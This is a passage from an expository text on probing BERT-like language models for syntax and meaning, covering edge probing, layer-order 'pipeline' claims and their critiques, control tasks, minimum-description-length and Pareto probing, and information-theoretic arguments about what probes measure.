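Spans vary in length, but the classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the probe takes a weighted average of the vectors in each span. It first multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, and a small attention mechanism sets the weights. In "strawberry ice cream", it could learn to put most of the weight on "cream". If there are two spans, the probe concatenates their averages. A two-layer network then computes a separate probability for each possible label, so several labels can be right at once. Training fits the matrix,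 the attention mechanism and the two-layer network, while BERT stays frozen. This probe can learn more of the task by itself than a linear probe can, so its scores are harder to interpret.

Three of the eight tasks concern syntax:

- In part-of-speech tagging, the span is a single word, such as "brand" in "it is a global brand", and the label is "noun".
- In constituent labeling, the span is a whole constituent. For "is a global brand", the label is "verb phrase".
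- In dependency labeling, the spans are a word and its governor. For "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", the label is "nominal subject".

The other five concern meaning to varying degrees. Entity labeling sorts names into people, organisations, places and so on. Semantic role labeling identifies who did what to whom, for example that Mary is the one who pushed. Semantic proto-role labeling identifies finer properties of a participant, such as whether Mary was aware of pushing. Coreference resolution determines whether two expressions, such as "Disney" and "it", refer to the same thing. Relation classification names a real-world relation between two things, such as cause and effect.

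For coreference, Tenney and his co-authors added a harder set of examples based on a test called the Winograd schema. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could grammatically refer to either the characters or the audiences, so a reader has to use the sentence's meaning to tell which.

All the scores are F1. They aren't comparable with a parser's scores or with the structural probe's UUAS, because the probe is given spans that annotators have already marked. A dependency score of 95 means the probe labels known links well, but it doesn't measure whether the probe could find them.

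### What context adds

Many labels are easy to guess from the words alone. If the spans are "the" and a noun, for example, the relation is almost certainly determiner. For each model, Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on vectors that contain no context. For BERT, these are the token vectors that the first layer takes as input. The table compares this *lexical baseline* with a probe that uses a learned weighted average of all of BERT-large's layers. The last column gives the gain as a share of the difference between the baseline and a perfect score.

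| Task | Lexical baseline | BERT-large | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 | 67% |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Coreference, Winograd | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 | 18% |
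| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |

Tenney and his colleagues concluded that context improves the vectors mostly on syntactic tasks, and that the vectors encode syntax more than higher-level meaning. The pattern is clearest in the models that preceded BERT. ELMo gained 15.4 points over its lexical baseline on constituents and 13.6 on dependencies. It gained 8.7 on coreference and at most 4.7 on proto-roles, and lost 0.8 on the Winograd examples. Among semantic roles, it gained 19.0 points on the core roles of agent and patient, which depend closely on syntax, but 8.8 on roles such as purpose and cause.

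The contrast is weaker with BERT-large, which gains slightly more on ordinary coreference than on dependencies. Its proto-role gains remain small, and its Winograd score is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Its largest gain is on relations, supposedly one of the most semantic tasks, but many of these examples are easier than they look. For example, the word "caused" anywhere in the sentence suggests a cause-effect relation. When the researchers gave the lexical probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain on this task.

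Two more baselines, both for ELMo, help explain where the gains come from. In one, the researchers replaced all the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random matrices. This baseline resembles Hewitt and Manning's random recurrent layer. The random network still beat the lexical baseline, but the trained weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's average gain.

Tenney and colleagues also let the lexical probe use the vectors of a few neighbouring words. One neighbour on each side closed 72% of the average gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo, and two closed 79%. On constituents, the probe with two neighbours on each side did as well as the ELMo probe. ELMo kept a larger lead on coreference, proto-roles and non-core semantic roles.

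A good score on constituent labels is therefore poor evidence that a model encodes long-range structure, since a five-word window contains enough information for most of them. Long dependencies are a better test, and ELMo did well on them. Its score on dependency labels fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens further apart, while the scores of the random network and the small-window probes fell rapidly. Tenney and his co-authors didn't repeat these two baselines for BERT, so their results don't show how much of BERT's gain is local.

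### Two ways to assign a task to a layer

Probes scored higher with a weighted average of all of BERT-large's layers than with a combination of only its token vectors and last layer. The mean score was 87.3 with the weighted average and 84.2 with the combination. On constituents, the scores were 87.0 and 80.1. Some of the information must be easier to extract from the middle of the network than from the top.

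In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tried to find out which of BERT's layers hold each kind of linguistic information. The pipeline in the title is older language software that analysed text in stages. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later programs identified names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order, and proposed two ways to measure this.

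The first uses the weights of the average. For a given task, the probe's input for word i is

γ · Σ over layers ℓ of s(ℓ) · h(ℓ, i)

where h(ℓ, i) is the word's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a learned scale, and the *mixing weights* s(ℓ) are positive numbers that add up to 1. Layer 0 stands for the token vectors, before any context. Training fits the mixing weights together with the rest of the probe. Their *centre of gravity*, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its weight.

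To compute the other measure, the *expected layer*, the researchers trained a series of probes, the first with access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the score with layers 0 to ℓ minus the score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), where both sums start at layer 1.

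Here is an invented model with three layers above the token vectors:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Score with layers up to this one | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Gain | – | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0. The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 0)/30 = 1.33. The centre of gravity is higher because layer 3 has the largest mixing weight but adds nothing to the score. This can happen if layer 3 contains the same information as layers 1 and 2 in a form that suits the probe better. The expected layer is based on the first layer at which a probe can get an example right, while the mixing weights reflect how much a probe uses each layer when it has them all.

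The real results differ in the same direction. In BERT-large, the gains for many tasks were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow cues. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the score, so they may be more informative about the difficult examples.

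### The order, and a sentence that departs from it

Tenney and colleagues report the same order on both measures: parts of speech, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base has half as many layers as BERT-large but showed roughly the same order, and each task was at about the same relative depth. The structural probe's best layers are also at similar relative depths in the two models.

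The tasks also differed in how concentrated they were in particular layers. The researchers measured this by computing the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the weights and the gains from an even distribution over the layers, which is 0 if all layers count equally. Syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to even, and the score rose gradually through nearly the whole network.

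If the weights on layers 0 to 24 are all equal, the centre of gravity is 12, whatever the task. A value near 12 can therefore mean either that the middle layers matter most or that all layers matter equally.

Entities are hard to place in this order. A probe could label many of them after layer 1, but labelling kept improving into the high layers, perhaps because of fine distinctions, such as between an organisation and a country. The paper's abstract lists entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the order given in its results section omits them.

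The order is an average over many examples, most of them easy. For example, probes with access only to layer 0 already got 89% of the part-of-speech tags right. To study harder cases, the researchers looked for sentences where the probes' predictions were uncertain, and followed those predictions through the layers of BERT-base.

One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The early probes labeled "toronto" as a place. According to Tenney and colleagues' conference poster, the label for its semantic role, the thing that someone "smoked", was stable by layer 2 or 3. Between layers 3 and 7 the entity label changed from place to organisation, the correct label, since "toronto" is a baseball team here. In a strict pipeline, entity labeling would have finished before the semantic roles were available.

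In another sentence, "china today" is the name of a television network. The early probes labeled "today" as a common noun and a date. The predicted part of speech changed in layers 3 to 5 and the entity type in layers 4 and 5, and the correct role became a candidate from layer 6 on. The labels changed here too, but roughly in pipeline order.

Tenney and colleagues describe BERT as revising its decisions in such cases, but their evidence for this is indirect. Each prediction comes from a separately trained probe, and BERT itself never outputs an entity label. The order of the predictions also doesn't show that the role of "toronto" caused its entity label to change, since both could depend on the word "playoffs".

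The researchers call their work exploratory and acknowledge that finding a pattern does not show how BERT uses it. This is a serious gap in the comparison with the old software pipeline, where the parser needed the part-of-speech tags. Neither the centre of gravity nor the expected layer tests whether BERT's middle layers need the part-of-speech information in the lower ones.

### Longer spans and later layers

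Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings but disputed the interpretation. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are, as well as in their place on a scale from grammar to meaning. A pronoun and its antecedent are often far apart, while most names are short. If BERT needs more layers to combine distant words, coreference would come late for that reason alone.

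They measured *context length* as the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one, or the span's length if there was only one. They then recomputed BERT-base's expected layers separately for examples in different length ranges. Their seven tasks leave out part-of-speech tagging, where every span is one word. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

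Differences in example length can even reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose the expected layer for dependencies is 2 on short examples and 4 on long ones, while for entities it is 3 on short examples and 5 on long ones. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short, the weighted averages are 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8 for dependencies and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 for entities, so entities come earlier overall.

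Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length range, but the order reversed when they compared only dependencies of length 9 or more with entities of length 3 to 5. The length-controlled result agrees with the original abstract, which places parsing before entities, so controlling for length doesn't always produce evidence against the pipeline.

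They recommend giving two tasks the same distribution of lengths so that the comparison is fair. In the invented example, if 90% of the examples were long for both tasks, the averages would be 3.8 for dependencies and 4.8 for entities. In the real data, this correction made the difference between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, and removed 86% of the difference between another pair.

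They found that suitable choices of length can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. This count allows each task its own distribution of lengths, including very lopsided ones, so it measures how far a choice of test sentences could distort the ranking. The 196 rankings are fewer than 4% of the 5,040 possible, so some of the order is robust to length.

Context length is also an imperfect measure of how much context a task needs. "Toronto" is a single word, so its context length is minimal, but a reader needs several other words to recognise it as a team. Controlling for context length would not remove the effect of context outside the spans.

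### Late, or just spread out?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the order statistically and found that the expected layer supports it more strongly than the centre of gravity does. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated at 0.933 with the task's position in the pipeline. The centre of gravity correlated at only 0.319, which could easily be chance with so few tasks (p = 0.44).

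They then found that the concentration of the gains correlated with the pipeline order almost as strongly, at −0.869. Later tasks have gains spread more evenly over the layers, which could also explain their higher expected layers. In the invented model above, gains of 20, 10 and 0 give an expected layer of 1.33. Gains of 10, 10 and 10 would give 2.0, even though the task would have no particular location. Niu and colleagues argue that the results are equally consistent with syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. For every task, the largest gain came in one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first layer.

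They also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because the numbers only give an order. An average does have some meaning, since each layer is a processing step. But one layer may do far more than another, so an average of 8 for one task and 6 for another doesn't show that the first needs a third more processing.

Their own probe, GridLoc, computes new weights over layers and word positions for each sentence, instead of using one set of mixing weights for all sentences. They trained it on the ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, with 20 random starting points. The layer with the highest weight changed with the starting point. It also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. The weights on word positions were more stable. The probe put its weight on the verb when predicting the tense of the main verb, and on the subject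 noun when predicting the number of the subject.

GridLoc relied on different layers for surface properties, such as sentence length, than for the other tasks. Its layers showed almost no order between syntactic and semantic tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.134. This is weak evidence about Tenney's order, because the set contains nothing like coreference or semantic roles, and its "semantic" tasks include tense and the number of the subject and object. A reviewer objected that these are arguably syntactic, and Niu and his co-authors agreed.

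### Where information first appears

In an older pipeline, the stage where information first becomes available matters, however long later stages pass it on. The layer with the highest probe accuracy doesn't show where that happens. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured how much more accurate a probe was when given a layer and the one before it than when given the earlier layer alone. They chose pairs of tasks that differ in difficulty but not in format, and used them to test BERT models for seven languages.

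One pair separates words used as their most usual part of speech from words used as a less usual one, which a model needs more context to tag. On average, accuracy peaked at layer 3.6 for the usual tags and, as expected, later for the unusual ones, at layer 6.1. But the largest gain came at layer 2.1 for the usual tags and layer 1.3 for the unusual ones. The first three layers contributed about three quarters of the total gain in both groups.

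In the other pair, the probe had to find either a word's governor or the governor of its governor. The early layers contributed more to the simpler task, as expected from a pipeline, but the layer with the largest gain was on average about the same for both tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that neither pattern was consistent across the seven models.

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, found some support for a difference between layers without training a probe. They examined BERT's predictions for masked words layer by layer and found the same general localisation that probing studies had reported. However, the layers for syntactic and semantic information differed between categories of words, so no single sequence of layers fits every word.

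These tests support a weaker claim than the one in the title of the 2019 paper. On average, probes need more layers for some tasks, such as coreference, than for parts of speech. Part of this difference comes from the distance between the words, and part from gains that continue over many layers. The results don't show a series of stages, each finishing before the next begins.

### From phrases to the whole tree

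Comparisons within a single task avoid some of the difficulty of comparing parsing with coreference. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) combined the expected layer with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to test which parts of a dependency tree appear first. For each layer ℓ, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of layers 0 to ℓ. They then computed UUAS separately for the links between the root verb and its direct dependents and for the links inside the phrases below the verb.

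In "The concert caused a major stir", the upper links join "caused" to "concert" and to "stir". The lower links join "The" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir". If BERT encodes the phrases first, the lower links should have lower expected layers.

Lower links had earlier expected layers than upper links in both BERT-base and BERT-large, and in all four sentence patterns tested. The sentences came from Wikipedia and had only one clause. In GPT-2, an earlier left-to-right model from OpenAI, the upper and lower links had similar expected layers. The bottom-up order may therefore depend on BERT's access to the context on both sides of a word, though the two models also differ in other ways.

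Slobodkin's objection applies here too. Links to the root verb will often be longer than links inside a phrase. For example, "caused" and "stir" are three words apart, while "the" is next to "concert". Someya and colleagues grouped the links by their place in the tree but did not match them for length, so BERT could encode short links before long ones without building phrases.

They also compared the layers at which links appeared with BERT's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, using sentences with another noun between subject and verb, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base scored the correct verb form higher in 984 of 1,000 pairs, and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base failed, the links to the root verb tended to appear in earlier layers than when it succeeded. When BERT-large failed, they tended to appear in later layers. The researchers suggest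 that subject and verb are best connected within a certain range of layers, and that a model can connect them too early or too late.

That is a lot to infer from 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, especially since the two patterns are opposite. The researchers also observed the timing without changing it, so an early or late link could be a by-product of whatever caused the error.

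## Whether a probe's score measures BERT or the probe

A part-of-speech probe could score well without using any grammar in BERT's vectors, by recognising each word from its vector and remembering the word's usual tag. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing* that a lookup table built from the training labels, without any vectors, tags 86% of English words correctly. If the vectors preserve everything in the sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, including complex ones such as parsing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore ask, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, whether a high score shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task.

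### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang test this by giving the probe a *control task*, which has nothing to do with language. For the part-of-speech version, they assign each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "ran" always a number. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag and can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data.

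They built a second control task for predicting each word's governor. It randomly assigns each distinct word a rule that links it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

*Selectivity* is accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo rather than BERT, using the first contextual layer and the Penn Treebank. The table shows their results. The simplest probe for governors is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words with a single matrix.

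| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Governor | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the hidden layer of 1,000 units raises the linguistic score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6. The larger probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Edge-probing scores should be read with the same caution.

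Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most common way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better, leaving part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2% and raising selectivity to 16.6. However, a probe with fewer weights can still memorise more. The 10-unit probe has about 11,000 weights and the linear probe about 46,000, yet the 10-unit probe scored 80.6% on the control task, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe.

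Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but selectivity is higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses this to guess tags. With a one-hidden-layer probe, selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on an untrained network, although accuracy was 97.0% and 97.1%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that training had put nothing about parts of speech into the second layer.

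Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, ran the same control tasks on BERT-base. They projected the vectors to a small number of dimensions before applying a probe with a hidden layer, and looked for the smallest number of dimensions that brought accuracy within 5 points of the best. At layer 8, the probe needed 7 dimensions for parts of speech, reaching 88% accuracy, and 256 for the random tags, reaching 75%. BERT's part-of-speech information is therefore much more compact than the information needed to identify words. Accuracy on the random tags fell from 80% at the first contextual layer to 68% at the last, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words become harder to recognise in later layers.

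The result for governors was less clear. At layers 0, 1 and 4, the probe did better on the control task than on the real one, and the control task needed no more dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas think this control is too easy, because it has only three possible rules.

In both studies, control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. For example, a prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the representation. That assumption is too strong, because the random labels depend on word identity, which the vectors encode.

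Selectivity remains a standard check. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as the way to test whether a high score reflects the probe's capacity. But the control has to match the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recovering a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

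### Counting the bits

Selectivity compares two final accuracies, which can be similar even if one task was much harder to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose also measuring how hard a task is to learn. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, the message can be short.

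This works because an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so a fair measure has to include the bits needed to give it to him.

In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without using the vectors, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

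t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels, each with the probability it had when Alice sent it.

Suppose there are 800 words and four possible tags. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Labels already known | Probability, real tags | Bits | Probability, random tags | Bits |
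|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.30 | 174 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | | 292 | | 703 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate on new text. The random tags still take more than twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples before it could predict them. When labels follow a strong regularity, a probe can learn it from the first few examples, and the remaining labels then take few bits.

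Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative. This can happen because a vector without context can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, while the word's random tag is always the same. The code for the random tags is still 1.75 times as long as the code for the real ones. When Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and depths of probe on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code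 for the real tags.

Code length also ranked layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random starting point, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another the order reversed (97.38% against 97.48%). The two layers' code lengths remained clearly different.

In a second version, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and training removes units that lengthen the total message. On layer 0, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two versions agreed closely, so needing little data and needing few units both seem to be signs of the same strong regularity in the vectors.

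Voita and Titov also repeated most of the edge-probing tasks on ELMo. On constituent labels, the accuracies were 75.9% without context, 77.6% with an untrained first layer and 86.4% with the trained one. The online codes were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 thousand bits long, respectively. Compared with no context, the untrained layer shortened the code by 6% and the trained layer by 50%.

### Accuracy against complexity

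Code length combines accuracy and complexity in one number, which depends on how the researcher penalises complexity. In the version that sends the weights, the penalty depends on a prior assumption about which weights are likely. Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher could choose this assumption to favour some probes. In *Pareto Probing*, they propose reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead.

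They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as a criterion by itself. Researchers who want only accuracy will end up building the best possible part-of-speech tagger, which is ordinary language engineering. If simplicity is the only goal, BERT does worse than one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. A very simple probe can use little more than that, and one-hot vectors provide it in the most convenient form.

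A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes for a representation form a curve, and the area under it, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarises the accuracy the representation allows across all levels of complexity. If complexity runs from 0 to 1, representation X might allow 70% accuracy at complexity 0.2 and 90% at 0.6, while Y allows 80% and 85% at the same complexities. The areas are 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.64 for X and 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.66 for Y. Y has the larger area, but X is better for anyone willing to use the more complex probe. Pimentel and his co-authors therefore recommend always showing the curves along with the areas.

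They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its matrix and by the matrix's nuclear norm, a measure of its overall size. For networks with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels over all the words in the training text and measured how many the network could memorise. Unlike in a control task, the same word can then have different labels in different places, so the network can't memorise the labels by recognising words alone.

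Oddly, when the nuclear norm was the measure of complexity, part-of-speech probes were more accurate on one-hot vectors and fastText, a set of static word vectors, than on multilingual BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and his co-authors attribute this to the task, since word identity alone determines most of the tags. Labeling known dependency links, one of the edge-probing tasks, has a similar weakness, as a lookup table got 68% of those labels right in English.

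They then trained the probe to find every word's governor, which requires information about the whole sentence. The probe was a standard parser without the component that mixes information between words. The hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also clearly led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it had 0.25 to fastText's 0.27. Marathi had by far the smallest treebank of the five languages. So the apparent advantage of static vectors on parts of speech depended on choosing a task where context matters less.

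### An argument against simple probes

All of these methods penalise a probe in some way for being powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this is a mistake. They say researchers who want to know how much information the vectors contain about a property should use the best probe they can train.

They define that amount as the *mutual information* between the property T and the representation R:

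I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the labels, which is the average uncertainty in bits before anyone sees the vector. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In their English data, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. With multilingual BERT's vectors, their best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the estimated information is 3.38 bits.

Apart from sampling error, a probe's average cross-entropy per label can't be less than H(T | R), because no probe can predict the labels better than the true probabilities do. The estimate of the information is therefore a lower bound, and a better probe brings it closer to the true value. On this definition, learning the task and finding the information in the vectors are the same, so Hewitt and Liang's question is a false dichotomy.

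The argument then takes a more damaging turn. It assumes that BERT never computes the same vector for two different sentences or positions. This is a mild assumption, since there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, although the paper ignores the finite precision of real computers. If S is the sentence, then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Each "≥" applies the data-processing inequality, the theorem that computing something from data can't add information about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. Different sentences always give different vectors, so a function, BERT⁻¹, can recover the sentence from them. Applying it can't add information either. The result is the original sentence, so the chain begins and ends with the same quantity,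 and everything in between must equal it.

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and we can know this without an experiment. The same is true of any network that gives different sentences different vectors, even one with random weights. Pimentel and his co-authors conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, such as how much context helps determine a word's part of speech, but we can't learn anything about the representation.

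Pimentel and his co-authors also criticise control tasks. Real language is ambiguous, but a control task gives each word the same label everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. Selectivity therefore rewards probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that the probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and suspected that it was combining features too freely. Pimentel and his co-authors reply that this probe is still more accurate overall, and so misleads less often. Its accuracy is only 0.1 points higher than that of the probe without a hidden layer, so this example is weak evidence either way.

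"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, but its own measurements show the limits of this approach. The estimate for part of speech was higher with multilingual BERT than with fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because they also determine which word is present, and therefore its fastText vector. BERT's estimate was lower because the probes had limited data and could not extract everything, so even the best probes were measuring how easy the information was to extract.

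On dependency labels, BERT did better than fastText in every language, by at most 12% of the labels' entropy. The gain is larger as a share of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. In English, BERT reduced that uncertainty by more than half, from 1.00 bits to 0.45 bits.

Pimentel and his co-authors accept that BERT might make syntactic information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define "easier" rigorously. A probe's number of layers is not an adequate measure, because a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate practically any function.

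### Information for a limited class of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but in practice the plain text is far more informative.

To capture the difference, they first fix a class V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The *V-entropy* H_V(T | R) is the lowest average cost in bits that any member of V can achieve when predicting T from R. *V-information* is the resulting reduction in uncertainty:

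I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest loss that predictors in V can achieve without access to R. The class must include predictors that ignore R, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For any smaller class, the data-processing inequality does not hold, so computation can create usable information.

In the earlier example, a layer encodes grammatical number as the product of two coordinates. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the best logistic probe assigns every case a probability of 0.5, so the V-information for linear probes is 0. (A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, but its loss on the fourth outweighs the gain on the others.) If the next layer stores the product in a separate coordinate, V-information rises to 1 bit while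 mutual information stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also prove that V-information can be estimated reliably from a limited sample if V is not too complex, which gives researchers a practical reason to prefer a simple class. Mutual information between high-dimensional vectors, by contrast, is hard to estimate.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use V-information to answer the information-theoretic argument. They accept that BERT's vectors can't have more mutual information with a property than the sentence does, but conclude that probing was never meant to measure mutual information. In their view, BERT is useful because it makes properties accessible to a given class of probes, and choosing the class means stating a hypothesis about the form of the encoding. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe tests one such hypothesis.

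The same paper corrects a flaw in the usual comparison with a baseline. Suppose a layer encodes only what the word itself doesn't determine about its part of speech, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. If the tags have an entropy of 2 bits, a probe on word identity might leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, a probe on the layer 1.8, and a probe on both none. The layer then provides 0.2 bits of information and the baseline 1.8, so subtracting gives 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6 bits, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing. In *conditional probing*, the researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the layer. Adding the layer reduces the uncertainty from 0.2 bits to 0, so it contributes 0.2 bits.

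Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing with linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT. In the ordinary comparison, ELMo's first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the static vectors, and its second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the second layer's apparent loss was of information already available from the word alone. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that depends on context persisted much deeper. Conditional probing did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

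If BERT behaves the same way, its part-of-speech score could fall in the upper layers because word identity becomes less accessible, without any loss of information from context. This possibility complicates any attempt to assign parts of speech to BERT's early layers.

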